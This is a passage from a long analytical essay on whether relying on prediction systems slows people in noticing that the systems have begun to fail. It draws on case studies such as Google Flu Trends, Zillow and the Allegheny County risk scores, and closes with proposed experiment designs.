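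These are among the best results for any remedy, and the warning doesn't require anyone to know the outcome. But it responds only to unusual input values. It would appear for a 97-year-old if the developers' data included no patients over 95. If the hospital adopted a better treatment for pneumonia, the warning would not appear for a 70-year-old with the disease, because the new treatment would not make the patient's age or pulse unusual. It would also miss a new troponin test whose results fell within the old range.

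### Practice, training and accountability

The evidence on training people to find a system's faults is discouraging. *To Err Is AI!* (He, Bharos and Gadiraju, 2024) asked 234 people to decide whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from an AI that was right in eight of ten cases. Between two rounds of ten reviews, most participants practised on eight more. They judged whether the AI's advice was right, corrected the words it had highlighted as evidence, and then saw what they had missed.

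The practice did not improve their estimates of the AI's accuracy. Across the study, people thought the AI had been right in about six cases out of ten. Among those who practised, accuracy fell from 67% to 63%, and they switched to the AI's answer in 28% of disagreements, down from 34%. Switching fell most, from 39% to 29%, among people who saw the AI's worst examples first.

He and colleagues think that seeing the AI's weaknesses early made people less willing to rely on it. The AI was right in only half of the practice cases, so people had some reason to lower their opinion of it. Tiredness may also have contributed, since the session took about 51 minutes and the changes in reliance did not differ significantly from those in a control group that did eight ordinary reviews instead. Either way, people seem to have learned from the practice that the AI makes mistakes, but not how to tell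 which advice to doubt.

More specific training might do better, such as teaching users to ignore a driving system's advice on motorways at night. But such training covers failures the developers already know about, and an assumption failure is usually new.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and their colleagues had more success with training in the cockpit simulation. Students who learned about automation bias and the mistakes it leads to made fewer commission errors, but as many omission errors as before. It is easier to remember to question an instruction than to look for a problem without being prompted. After the same training, a nurse might question more of the flags on the screen and still overlook very old patients who deteriorate without being flagged.

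Accountability had a broader effect. In another of their experiments, students held accountable for their overall performance or decision accuracy showed less automation bias. Professional pilots who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it against other instruments more often and made fewer errors, although careful pilots may feel more accountable to begin with. Many pilots also remembered seeing confirming signals that had not been there, so asking people afterwards whether they checked is a poor way to hold them accountable.

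If accountability makes people check more, they could detect a fall in accuracy much sooner. Someone who checks one case in ten would need about 675 cases to have enough evidence that accuracy had fallen from 90% to 80%, while someone who checks three in ten would need about 225. None of these training and accountability studies tested this, because none included a lasting change.

### Forecasting before seeing the prediction

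Making a forecast before seeing the system's answer is meant to restore the independent estimate that people lose when they start from that answer. All of Jones and colleagues' participants answered first, and this helped those who were right and confident. Among people whose first answer was correct, an estimated 82% of those who were 50% confident were persuaded by the model, compared with 60% of those who were 90% confident. Among people whose first answer was wrong, confidence made little difference to whether they were persuaded.

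Forecasting first gives limited protection, because people's confidence was a poor guide to whether they were right, and 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Forecasting first also did not lead people without feedback to distrust an adviser that had been wrong four times. Everyone in these experiments answered first, so the experiments do not show how much worse people would have done otherwise.

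The greater benefit may come from the written record. Doctors could write down their own estimates for a sample of patients before looking at the score. If the doctors and the score both become less accurate, the patients have probably become harder to predict. If only the score becomes less accurate, the problem is probably in the score. A record of the score's accuracy alone cannot distinguish these cases. A sample is enough, whereas estimating every patient's risk twice would use up much of the time that the score saves.

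### How a drift alarm works

A drift alarm is software that watches a prediction system for signs that its accuracy or its inputs have changed. The simplest kind keeps a running total of evidence. On the invented ward, an alarm meant to notice a fall in risk from 20% to 10% would work like this for patients with a score near 20%:

$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + w_n)$$

Here *S* is the total after *n* patients and *w* is the weight of evidence from the latest one. A patient who stays well adds ln(0.9/0.8), or 0.12. A patient who deteriorates subtracts ln(0.2/0.1), or 0.69. The total never goes below zero, so a long good record cannot offset later errors. This is an advantage over a person who gives every past case equal weight.

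Suppose the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3. A run of 26 patients who stay well would set it off. After a real fall in risk, it would sound after about 60 patients on average. If nothing had changed, it would sound by mistake about once every 500 patients. With ten such patients a week, the ward would learn of the failure after about six weeks and have a false alarm about once a year. A higher threshold would lengthen both the delay in detecting a failure and the time between false alarms.

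The alarm also has background assumptions. It is designed to detect a fall in risk. If the true risk rose from 20% to 30%, the total would stay near zero and the alarm would be no more likely to sound than before. The hospital would need a second alarm to detect a rise. Both alarms would also depend on staff recording deterioration in the same way as before.

Late outcomes are a bigger limitation. The Veterans Health Administration uses a score that predicts hospitalisation or death within 90 days. If a similar score covered ten relevant patients a day, the 60 outcomes needed for the alarm would take six days of patients, plus 90 days for the last results to be complete. The alarm would sound about 96 days after the change, after about 960 predictions. A better statistical method could shorten that delay by at most a few days.

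An alarm that compares predictions with outcomes can fail when acting on a prediction hides or prevents the outcome. A bank never sees whether the applicants it rejects would have repaid, so its alarm cannot detect that the score has begun to reject good borrowers. On a hospital ward, if staff act on a useful prediction and prevent the outcome, the alarm counts the prediction as an error.

An alarm that monitors inputs doesn't have to wait for outcomes. If the share of patients over 90 rises from 2% to 8% after the hospital takes over the clinic, an ideal observer needs about 57 patients to get 20-to-1 evidence of the change. But this alarm would not sound when a better treatment changes the outcomes of patients with the same inputs. It would also sound for harmless changes, and the shift in inputs at the Veterans Health Administration may have been one.

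### Relying on the alarm

Staff can come to depend on a drift alarm just as they depend on the score, though direct evidence of this is lacking. The original automation-bias experiment in effect tested an alarm, and students missed 41% of the events that the alarm failed to announce. In the fact-checking study by Agarwal and Moehring, people made less effort when the AI was confident. An alarm that stays silent could likewise reduce effort on a ward, because staff could take the silence to mean that someone or something is already checking.

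Whether an alarm helps depends on how much less people watch because of it. Suppose that staff notice half of all failures within a month without an alarm, and that an alarm catches 70%. If staff keep watching and notice half of the failures the alarm misses, the two together catch 85%. If they stop watching, detection falls to 70%, which is still better than having no alarm. But if the alarm catches only 40%, because it monitors inputs and most failures concern outcomes, fewer failures are caught when staff stop watching than when they had no alarm.

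False alarms cause the opposite problem. Suppose a hospital monitors ten scores, each with one false alarm a year and one real failure every five years. Even if the alarms catch every failure, staff will get ten false alarms and two real ones in a typical year. Someone who dismisses them all will be right five times out of six, but will get no better at recognising real failures.

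## Evidence from organisations whose predictions failed

Experiments on reliance seldom last more than a few hours, and participants lose little by being wrong. Organisations use prediction systems for years on important decisions, and a few have kept records of what staff did when the predictions were wrong. The most useful records let researchers compare how staff treated right and wrong predictions from the same system.

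### Wrong risk scores in Allegheny County

When someone phones the child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, a call worker decides whether the county should investigate. In August 2016 the county began showing these workers a risk score from 1 to 20, computed from county records on everyone involved. The score reflects the chance that a child will be removed from home or that someone will report the family again. If the part that predicts removal reached 18, the screen showed the label "mandatory screen-in", and the worker needed a supervisor's approval to close the report without an investigation.

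Some of the scores were wrong because database queries sometimes returned zeros for facts that were in the records, including a family's history with child welfare. Most displayed scores were still correct or nearly so. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated what the scores should have been and compared both sets of scores with the workers' decisions on 11,802 reports.

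Workers investigated 66% of the reports that carried the mandatory label, but only 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They distinguished more sharply when the displayed score was too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher and about 30% of the rest. Whatever score appeared, they were about equally likely to investigate reports that should have had the mandatory label, even when the displayed score for removal was more than 12 points too low.

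Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated reports with these scores about as often as reports for which the same score was correct. This may be because a phone call more readily gives a worker cause for concern than reassurance.

The investigators' findings suggest that the workers' judgment was sound. Among investigated reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, social workers offered services to more than half of the families whose displayed score was too low and to 15% of the others. The workers also took the score into account. Before they had it, they investigated 58% of the reports that would have had the mandatory label. Afterwards they investigated 71%, although the overall investigation rate stayed at about 45%.

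The workers had heard the call, and they could look up the correct values in the records that the score drew on. They had also learned the job before the score existed. They could therefore still make their own estimate, which Bainbridge thought people lose the ability to do when they only supervise a machine. De-Arteaga and colleagues leave open whether workers hired after 2016 would do as well.

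This is good evidence against the idea that a low score makes experienced staff complacent, so that they miss dangerous cases. But a false zero mattered only for a family that had something on record, so workers could see a history for many of the families with falsely low scores. A score that was too low for a reason absent from the records would have been harder to correct.

The results also do not show that anyone noticed the fault. Someone who gave equal weight to the score and their own impression of the call would produce much the same pattern without suspecting an error. De-Arteaga and colleagues say workers might have detected the fault if the screen had displayed the inputs, which suggests they did not.

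The workers' own decisions would hardly have revealed the fault. Suppose it raised the share of mandatory labels that were wrong from none to a fifth. If workers followed 57% of the wrong labels and 66% of all labels, they must have followed about 68% of the right ones, so the fault would have lowered the share of labels they followed from 68% to 66%. An ideal observer who watched only that share would need about 2,600 labelled reports to get 20-to-1 evidence of a change. The workers corrected many wrong scores one at a time without recognising the fault behind them, like the pilots who kept pushing the nose down without realising that ice had built up.

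### Managers who override a stocking model

An American car-parts retailer sells nearly half a million different parts, but a typical store has room for about 25,000. A model predicts which parts will sell, and a few managers can override its recommendations. The model has the least useful data for parts that are new or have volatile demand. If managers can sense where the model's assumptions are weak, they should override it more often for these parts, and their overrides should help more.

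*(When) Does Human Intervention in Predictive Analytics Judgments Help Or Hurt?* (Choi, Forker and colleagues, 2022) found that managers were more likely to override recommendations for volatile or newer parts. The effects were small, according to the researchers' figures in FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance*. Managers overrode about 48% of recommendations in the product category studied. The odds of an override were 5.71% higher for volatile parts than for steady ones, which would raise a 48% override rate to about 49%. The odds were 10% higher for a brand-new part than for a five-year-old one, which would raise the same rate to about 50%.

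Most of the overrides were probably mistakes. Bad overrides made up 38% of all decisions, so good ones can have made up only about 10%. In roughly another 10%, managers accepted a recommendation they could have improved. They therefore overrode about half of the recommendations that needed changing and nearly half of those that did not. This assumes that every bad override was unnecessary, though in some cases a change may have been needed in the opposite direction. Across all parts, the managers did about as well as chance at choosing which recommendations to change.

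*AI or human decisions* (2024), published by AICPA & CIMA, the accounting body that paid for the research, defines a good override as one that anticipated a change in the model's estimate of a part's chance of selling within three months. Managers therefore get credit for seeing a change before it appears in the model's estimate, which is close to detecting a failed assumption early, but not for seeing a change that never appears there.

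Managers may also override a model for reasons unrelated to doubts about it. Some of the stores belong to independent owners, who in the managers' experience watch their cash more closely and see the model as a sales ploy. When managers overrode the model for these stores, they removed a recommended part 37% of the time, compared with 7% for the company's own stores. FM magazine reports that decisions made under pressure from these owners were worse. Someone who counted every override as a sign of vigilance would have included some that came from an owner's reluctance to spend.

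Field experiments at other retailers have had mixed results on whether people improve on a system. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, also set at a car-parts retailer, overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%, although they raised it for products whose sales were still growing and lowered it for mature and declining ones. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs*, profitability rose by 4.92% at a spare-parts chain when merchants could change the forecasts used by an inventory algorithm. At the online fashion retailer Zalando, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues found that managers who overrode algorithmic prices could reduce profits, though the quality of their interventions varied widely.

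Revilla, Saenz and Seifert (2023), in *Human Artificial Intelligence Collaboration in Prediction*, contradict the stocking study on uncertainty. In their field experiment with about 1,888 retail products, people added the most value to the system's demand forecasts when uncertainty was low and the forecast was long-range, and the least when uncertainty was high and the forecast was short-range.

The two may be compatible, because demand can be hard to predict for different reasons. If a new part fits a car that has just become popular, a manager may know this before any sales data show it. If sales merely jump about from week to week, there is nothing for the manager to know, and reacting to each jump does harm. People in the urn experiments overreacted in this way when signals were noisy and change was rare, and planners at a British retailer seem to have done the same. Sroginis (2021),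 in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, found that the planners could identify special events worth adding to a forecasting model, but did so inconsistently and too often.

The profit figures from the two parts retailers compare a system that people can override with the same system left alone. There is no comparison with people working without the system, so such experiments can show whether people add anything to a system's predictions, but not whether the system has made them slower to notice change.

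### Why case histories mislead

Much of what people say about failed predictions comes from a few well-known cases, which are a biased sample. When someone notices a failure in its first week, staff fix it and usually nobody writes about it. Suppose organisations notice 90 of 100 failures within a month and the other ten only after a year. If researchers and journalists write about three of the quick cases and six of the slow ones, slow cases will make up two-thirds of the published cases but only a tenth of all failures.

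A case history also has no comparison group that worked without the predictions, and most of its dates come from public acts, such as an announcement or a newspaper article. Staff may have known for months that the predictions were failing and been waiting for a budget, a manager's decision or the end of the season. Closer attention would not have shortened such a delay, because it comes from incentives or procedure.

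### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate what share of visits to American doctors were for flu-like illness. Its estimates came out up to two weeks before the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public-health agency, published the share doctors had reported. Every estimate could therefore be checked against the CDC's figure within two weeks, which makes the long delay in this case surprising.

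| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| November 2008 | Google launches the system |
| Spring 2009 | It misses the first wave of the swine flu pandemic |
| September 2009 | Google replaces the model |
| June 2011 and February 2012 | Google reports changes to its search results that prompt more health searches |
| August 2011 | The estimates begin to run too high almost every week |
| January and February 2013 | Outsiders point out the error |
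| October 2013 | Google announces a revised model |
| October 2014 | Google introduces a model that uses CDC figures during the season |
| August 2015 | Google stops publishing its own estimates |

The model had learned what people search for in winter, and its first failure came suddenly when the pandemic arrived in spring. *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* (Olson, Konty and colleagues, 2013) reports that Google Flu Trends registered only 3% of the extra illness in the first national wave. Google had a new model running by September, fitted partly to data from that wave. In hindsight the new model captured 94% of the extra illness, and Google replaced its earlier estimates with the new model's. Anyone who then looked up the system's record would have seen estimates that followed the outbreak, even though the system had missed it at the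 time.

The second failure took much longer to come to light. On 19 August 2011, a team from Google and the CDC published *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook et al., 2011), which evaluated both models on data up to December 2009. Two days later, the system began a run in which its estimate was too high in 100 of 108 weeks, as *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer et al., 2014) reports.

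Estimates with no bias should be too high about half the time. For a rise from 50% to 93%, the average weight of evidence per week is

$$D = 0.93\,\ln\frac{0.93}{0.5} + 0.07\,\ln\frac{0.07}{0.5} \approx 0.44$$

The errors in Google's flu estimates came in runs, with one week's error predicting the next. An ideal observer would therefore have needed longer than the seven weeks or so it would take to get 20-to-1 evidence from independent errors. The evidence was still probably strong before the winter ended. In the first week of January 2012, Google's estimate was 2.86%, while the CDC's figure was 1.74%. The system also put the start of that flu season eight weeks too early, and made the same mistake a year later.

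The run drew public attention about 17 months after it began. In *Google Flu Trends appears to be overstating 2012-13 U.S. flu intensity*, Winstein (2013) charted the two series up to 26 January 2013 and marked a gap of 6.3 percentage points. In February, *Nature* reported that the system's estimate for the Christmas peak was almost double the CDC's.

People missed Google Flu Trends' errors partly because of how they measured them. Flu was mild in the winter of 2011–12, so an estimate about 65% too high was wrong by only 1.1 percentage points. Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues (2014) calculate in *Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick* that the error in points was about five times as large a year later. Correlation was no better as a warning, because it measures whether estimates rise and fall at the right times and ignores their size. Olson and colleagues found that in 2012–13 the system's weekly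 estimates still accounted for 90% of the variation in the CDC's figures, while overstating the season's extra illness by a factor of 2.7.

Google's procedure added to the delay. Stefansen (2014), in *Google Flu Trends gets a brand new engine*, explains that the company ran the model through each season and evaluated it at the end, without using the CDC's figures in between. Software detected and removed sudden jumps in searches, because news stories tend to cause bursts that last three to seven days. The assumption that these bursts would be short failed when searches stayed unusually high for a whole season, and the software did not react.

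The system's good record also mattered. Copeland, Romano and colleagues write in *Google Disease Trends* that Google evaluated the model after every season but did not update it each year, because the 2009 version had "performed quite well". Stefansen, also at Google, contradicts this, saying that the company retrained the original model once a year. The account in *Google Disease Trends* is the most direct sign in any of these cases that past success led people to leave a system alone. It does not show that they missed the errors, since engineers who checked the model every spring may well have seen the overestimate of 2011–12 and decided that an error of one percentage point was tolerable.

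Researchers agreed that the system had failed but disagreed about the cause. Copeland and colleagues thought heavy media coverage had led healthy people to search for flu. Lazer and colleagues objected that the errors began a year before the surge in coverage and that the 2009 model had handled earlier media panics. They thought changes to the search engine were a more likely cause. Google's revised model gave less weight to searches that coincided with news coverage. Its estimates were still too high in 23 of the next 31 weeks, and it put that winter's peak about 30% above the CDC's figure. One would expect this if the media explanation was wrong, because the revision would lower the estimates without restoring the link between searching and being ill.

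Outsiders who noticed a problem also had trouble reporting it. Lazer and colleagues found that a file labelled as the 2009 model's past estimates contained the 2008 model's instead. They could confirm this only from an archived copy of the website. Google's feedback form led to a page where the company said it could not reply, and they tried to reach its engineers without success.

The case provides less evidence about the people who used the estimates. The head of the CDC's flu surveillance team told *Nature* that she monitored the system "all the time", according to Santillana (2014), but her agency also had its own reports from doctors. Santillana adds that many people remained unaware of the accuracy problems. They might have been equally unaware of errors in another source, and nobody compared them with people who followed flu without Google's help. However, users could have had better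 estimates from simpler methods. Lazer and his co-authors found that even a projection from three-week-old CDC figures was more accurate.

The date Google Flu Trends closed does not show when anyone lost faith in it. Google's *The Next Chapter for Flu Trends* (2015) presents the closure as a decision to supply data to research institutions instead, and MobiHealthNews' *Google Flu Trends website shuts down* reports that Google said the closure did not reflect doubts about accuracy.

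### Zillow's home-buying programme

Zillow, an American property website, bought homes, renovated them and resold them. To make money, it had to forecast each home's sale price three to six months ahead. In the first half of 2021 prices rose faster than it had forecast, and it sold homes for more than expected. Then price growth began to slow while the company was buying faster than ever. It bought 9,680 homes between July and September and sold 3,032.

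On 18 October Zillow said it would sign no new contracts to buy homes that year, citing a shortage of renovation capacity. On 2 November it announced it would close its home-buying programme. It wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for many of them than it now expected to sell them for. In its shareholder letter for that quarter, the company said house prices had proved far less predictable than it had thought.

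If the forecasts began to run too high in the summer, Zillow acted within about four months, while it still owned most of the homes. That is fairly quick for a business that learns the outcome of a forecast only after several months. These dates don't fit well with the explanation people often give, that Zillow had blind faith in an algorithm.

The forecasts were already unreliable in the spring, when homes sold for more than predicted, but those errors made money. A company that is trying to grow has little reason to investigate a profitable error. The company's October explanation also shows why public dates are a poor guide to when people noticed a problem, since managers may have doubted the prices before they said so. The other large home-buying companies also set prices with algorithms, so they cannot be used to compare automated pricing with unaided human pricing.

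### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

The University of Michigan Hospital quickly detected a problem with its sepsis model. The state confirmed its first COVID-19 cases on 10 March 2020, and the hospital switched the model off in April, less than eight weeks later, because of spurious alerts.

Sepsis alerts also increased sharply at other hospitals. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) reports that the daily number of alerts rose by 43% around the time the virus arrived, while the number of patients in hospital fell by 35%. Alerts per patient therefore more than doubled. Some of the alerts will have been justified, because many of the remaining patients were very ill.

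This failure was easy to notice because it was sudden, the alerts interrupted people's work, and every nurse knew from the news that the patients had changed. If the pandemic had instead made the model miss cases, there would have been fewer alerts than usual, and staff would have had to find the missed patients some other way. The case also cannot show whether relying on the model slowed the staff's response, because they were short of time and might have silenced such disruptive alerts just as quickly if the alerts had been correct.

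### Weather forecasts and record extremes

AI weather models are a more recent example. They learn from past weather, so they rely on new cases resembling old ones. A record-breaking heatwave is outside what a place has experienced before, so this assumption is weakest when the forecast matters most. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2025) tested several leading AI models on such events in *Numerical models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. The models tended to forecast values that were too mild. A conventional physics-based model, run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind.

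The Centre put its own AI model into regular service in February 2025 but kept its physics-based model running alongside it. If the two forecasts for next week's temperatures differ, forecasters have a warning before the heat arrives, and the physics-based forecast does not depend on the past in the same way as the AI forecast. Few hospitals or retailers keep an equally good second forecast. Zhang and colleagues compared models and did not observe forecasters, so we cannot tell from their results how often people act on such a difference.

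### Finding polyps without AI

None of these cases tests whether people lose the skill needed to recognise a failure. The best-known evidence on this comes from four colonoscopy centres in Poland, which began using AI to point out polyps on the screen at the end of 2021. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025, *The Lancet Gastroenterology and Hepatology*) looked at examinations that 19 experienced doctors carried out without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

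The measure was the share of patients in whom the doctor found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer. When working without the AI, doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%) before their centres had it and in 145 of 648 (22.4%) afterwards. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall of six percentage points, although the true fall could be anywhere from about 1.6 to 10.5 points.

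It is less clear that the AI caused the fall. No group of centres went without AI over the same months, so anything else that changed that winter could be responsible. For example, the doctors were busier. The centres recorded 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, 734 of them with AI. Tired or hurried doctors find fewer polyps. The patients examined without AI may also have differed from earlier patients in ways the researchers could not adjust for.

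Even if the AI was responsible, the doctors may have become less attentive rather than less skilled. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget what an adenoma looks like, but doctors used to seeing a box around each polyp might search the screen less actively when no box can appear. A lapse of attention might also be easier to reverse than a loss of skill.

Either way, the fall could mean that doctors take longer to notice that the AI has begun to miss polyps, because they can catch its omissions only by seeing polyps it has not marked. If the AI caused the whole fall, and doctors' ability to catch its omissions fell in the same proportion, they would catch about a fifth fewer omissions and need about a quarter more examinations to collect the same evidence of a failure. That delay matters, but it is much smaller than the tenfold delay from checking only one case in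 ten.

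## What studies would support or refute the concern

Nobody seems to have run the most direct test of the concern, which would be to expose people with and without a prediction system to the same lasting change and record when each group notices it.

### What each position predicts

In the table, loss is how much worse people's decisions become after the change.

| Position | Detection delay | False alarms | Loss after the change |
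|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance slows noticing | Longer for aided people | About equal | Larger for aided people |
| People react quickly to failing algorithms | Shorter for aided people | More among aided people | Small and brief for aided people |
| Unaided people notice no sooner | About equal | About equal | About equal |

A study needs to report both how much accuracy falls when the assumptions fail and how accurate people still are afterward, because people who use automated predictions usually start from a higher level. If their accuracy falls from 90% to 75% while that of unaided people falls from 75% to 70%, the aided group has lost three times as much but still makes better decisions.

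Guo and colleagues also distinguish between the loss caused by following a system too often or too rarely and the loss caused by following it in the wrong cases. Suppose the best possible use of a failed score would give 80% correct decisions, and participants get 70%. Someone who followed the score as often as the participants do, but in the best-chosen cases, would get 74%. Six points of the ten-point loss then come from how often participants follow the score, and four come from the cases in which they follow it.

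### An experiment with an unaided control

The nearest existing experiment used chess. *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance* (Liu, 2026) reanalysed data from 100 people who chose a move, saw an AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. For about half of them, the suggestions were right 80% of the time for 20 problems, then 20% of the time for the last ten. The share of good final moves fell from 70% just before the change to 21% in the next five problems, then recovered to 33% in the last five. The 21% was about what people would have scored by accepting every suggestion. The advice caused the fall, since people's first choices showed no comparable drop.

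However, only the advice changed, so an unaided group would have had nothing to notice. An experiment could simulate the invented ward and have both groups encounter the new troponin test.

1. The experimenters assign people at random to work with or without a risk score. Everyone sees the same facts about each patient, including the troponin result, and predicts whether the patient will deteriorate.
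2. Everyone works through 1,000 cases in which nothing changes. One group has the score throughout, one gets it only for the last 100 cases, and one never has it. All three groups then have equal practice at the task, but the score's record differs in length.
3. For half of each group, the laboratory switches to the more sensitive test, and a positive result now means less than before. For the other half nothing changes, so any failure they report is a false alarm.
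4. The instructions never mention change. A general "report a problem" button covers anything from a spelling mistake to a faulty test.
5. Half of the participants learn every patient's outcome at once, and half never do.
6. Everyone has a second task, such as scheduling medicines, because Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found that people monitored very efficiently when they had nothing else to do.
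7. The session continues for several hundred cases after the change, so that the experimenters can record long delays.

If each case takes 20 seconds, the stable period lasts about five and a half hours, so participants would need several sessions.

In this design, the aided group sees everything the unaided group sees, plus the score. An ideal observer would notice a failed assumption at least as quickly with the score as without it. If the aided group takes longer to notice at the same rate of false alarms, the delay cannot be due to poorer evidence.

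The experimenters would measure the three steps of noticing separately. To find out whether people have seen an anomaly, they could record who opens the laboratory results or marks a patient as puzzling. Eye tracking may also help, since *Distinct oculomotor signatures for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance* links lapses during supervisory work to particular eye movements. The button would record when people conclude that something has failed, and a text box would show what they think it is. Their answers would help separate a diagnosis, such as "positive tests don't mean much any more", from what may only be a complaint, such as "too many alerts". To measure behaviour, the experimenters could track how often people with the score follow it over their own first estimate, and how much a positive troponin test raises the forecasts of people without it. They should ask for first estimates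 on only a few cases, because making one may help people notice.

A study in which the same people work first with the system and then without it would be cheaper to run, but its results would be hard to interpret. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes such a study, in which people checked health claims with an AI's help in the first four trials and alone in the last four. Accuracy fell from 89% to 69% in one group and from 92% to 64% in another. Losing the AI is an obvious explanation, but fatigue or practice may also have contributed, and the design cannot separate these effects.

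A weak comparison can also make automation look worse than it is. Videos of drivers asleep in cars that steer themselves don't establish that automation makes people drowsy. *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* points out that the same drivers might have fallen asleep in an ordinary car and driven off the road.

### Separating sensitivity from willingness to report

To compare groups that differ in how readily they report a failure, psychologists measure sensitivity, the ability to tell a real failure from none, with d′ ("d-prime"):

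$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

Here *H* is the share of people who report a failure when there is one, and *F* is the share who report one when there is none. The function *z* converts each share into a position on the standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. People who press the button at random have equal *H* and *F*, which makes d′ zero.

Suppose that 68% of unaided people report a real failure and 31% report one that has not happened, while the figures for aided people are 55% and 9%. (These are the rates that Tan and colleagues' curves give for two aids with different records, borrowed here for illustration.) Then

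$$d'_{\text{unaided}} = 0.47 - (-0.50) \approx 0.96 \qquad d'_{\text{aided}} = 0.13 - (-1.34) \approx 1.47$$

The aided group reports fewer real failures but has the higher d′, so an experimenter who counted only correct reports would wrongly conclude that the system had made people less attentive.

*Must AI Spell It Out?* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to alerts in a time-critical task with 114 participants. Participants dealt correctly with 86% of critical problems using one version of an AI assistant and 79% using another. The better version helped them distinguish real problems from spurious ones but did not reliably change how readily they clicked.

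A group that presses readily will also press early, so comparisons of delay must account for this too. One solution is to ask everyone after the last case how sure they are that something changed and when they think it did. The experimenters can then compare the groups at confidence levels that give both the same rate of false alarms. Asking at the end avoids alerting people during the task, but they may misremember when they first became suspicious.

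### How many people the experiment needs

Suppose the true detection rates are 68% without the system and 55% with it. The number of people needed in each group is

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\left[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,\right]}{(p_1-p_2)^2} = \frac{7.84 \times 0.465}{0.0169} \approx 216$$

The 1.96 sets a 5% limit on the chance of finding a difference when none exists, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of finding this difference if it exists.

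That makes 432 people who face the change. The simplest version also needs 432 people for whom nothing changes, for a total of 864. Adding the group that gets the score late raises the total to about 1,300. Testing whether outcome feedback alters the gap between aided and unaided people would take many more. Detecting a 13-percentage-point change in the gap would require four times as many people as detecting a 13-point gap in the first place, or about 3,500 for the version without the late group.

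The smaller versions are feasible. In *Tailored to you* (2026), a study of personalised language models, 999 of the 1,107 people who completed the first session went on to complete all five. At that drop-out rate, the simplest version would need to start with about 960 people.

Supporting a finding of "no difference" takes more participants. If two groups of 216 people had identical detection rates, the true rates could still differ by about nine percentage points in either direction. Narrowing that margin to five points would take about 715 people per group.

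### Planted cases in live work

Researchers could also test people at their jobs by mixing unmarked test cases with known answers into their real work. Airports already do this with X-ray machines that project stored pictures of guns, knives and bombs onto images of real luggage. After pressing a button, the screener learns whether the threat was planted.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these planted images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. Screeners who found more planted images also caught more of the real prohibited items that auditors tried to smuggle past them, so the method measures a real skill. But it overstates how well screeners detect real items, since they found 79% of the auditors' items, a lower rate than for the planted images. Their score on the images also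 rose over the years, perhaps because they had come to recognise some of them. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that artificial-looking details give some images away.

Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′, because the machines counted rejected bags without separating false alarms from rejections for other reasons, such as too much liquid. They also mention a risk that screeners will rely on the test itself. After the machine shows that a suspicious bag contains no planted image, a screener may wrongly assume the bag is safe.

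The machines at that airport had no automatic explosives detection, so the results describe unaided searching. An earlier American programme combined planted images with an automatic detector. Cormier and Fobes (1996), in *Test and Evaluation Plan for Threat Image Projection with the CTX 5000*, planned to test whether planted images kept screeners alert and could measure individual performance. The software cleared most harmless-looking bags automatically, and screeners examined only those that set off its alarm. Planted images could show whether screeners dismissed correct alarms, but not whether they would catch a bomb the software had missed, because they would never see that bag.

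Hospitals can plant cases too, though this is harder. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe added 100 old breast X-rays, half of which showed cancer, to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months, using invented names. The hospital's radiologists missed 30% of these cancers and raised false alarms on 20% of the healthy cases. When six of them later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, they missed 12% of the cancers and raised false alarms on 27% of the healthy cases.

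By the formula above, d′ was about 1.4 in the clinic and 1.8 in the laboratory, but with so few cases the gap could be due to chance. The clearer difference is that radiologists were less willing to report a cancer in the clinic, where cancers were rare. Evans and colleagues concede that the settings differed in other ways, but they could not have run both conditions in the clinic, because everyone would have noticed if half the cases were cancerous.

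A hospital could test the concern by giving some staff planted cases with wrong risk scores and others the same cases without scores. This would measure how often people catch single errors. It is much less suited to measuring whether they notice a lasting failure, because the system still works on the real patients. Suppose planted patients make up 3% of the work and all belong to one recognisable group, such as people over 90. If the score's accuracy in that group falls from 90% to 80%, an ideal observer who needs 67 of these cases to detect the drop will have to work through about 2,200 patients. A hospital could make the failure more visible by corrupting the scores of real patients, but no ethics committee should allow it.

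### Staggered introduction and a shared change

A hospital group that buys a risk score could introduce it on different wards at randomly chosen times. If the laboratory then replaced the troponin test everywhere on the same day, the wards still waiting for the score would serve as a control group. The planners would know the date of the new test in advance, so they could schedule the rollout to have the change fall in the middle.

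Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, propose a richer version. Some people always have the algorithm and some never do, while others gain it or lose it at different times. This makes it possible to separate effects that a plain comparison mixes together. Suppose that staff noticed the new test after these numbers of patients:

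| Experience with the score | Patients before noticing |
|---|---|
| Never had it | 60 |
| Has just received it | 80 |
| Has had it for two years | 150 |
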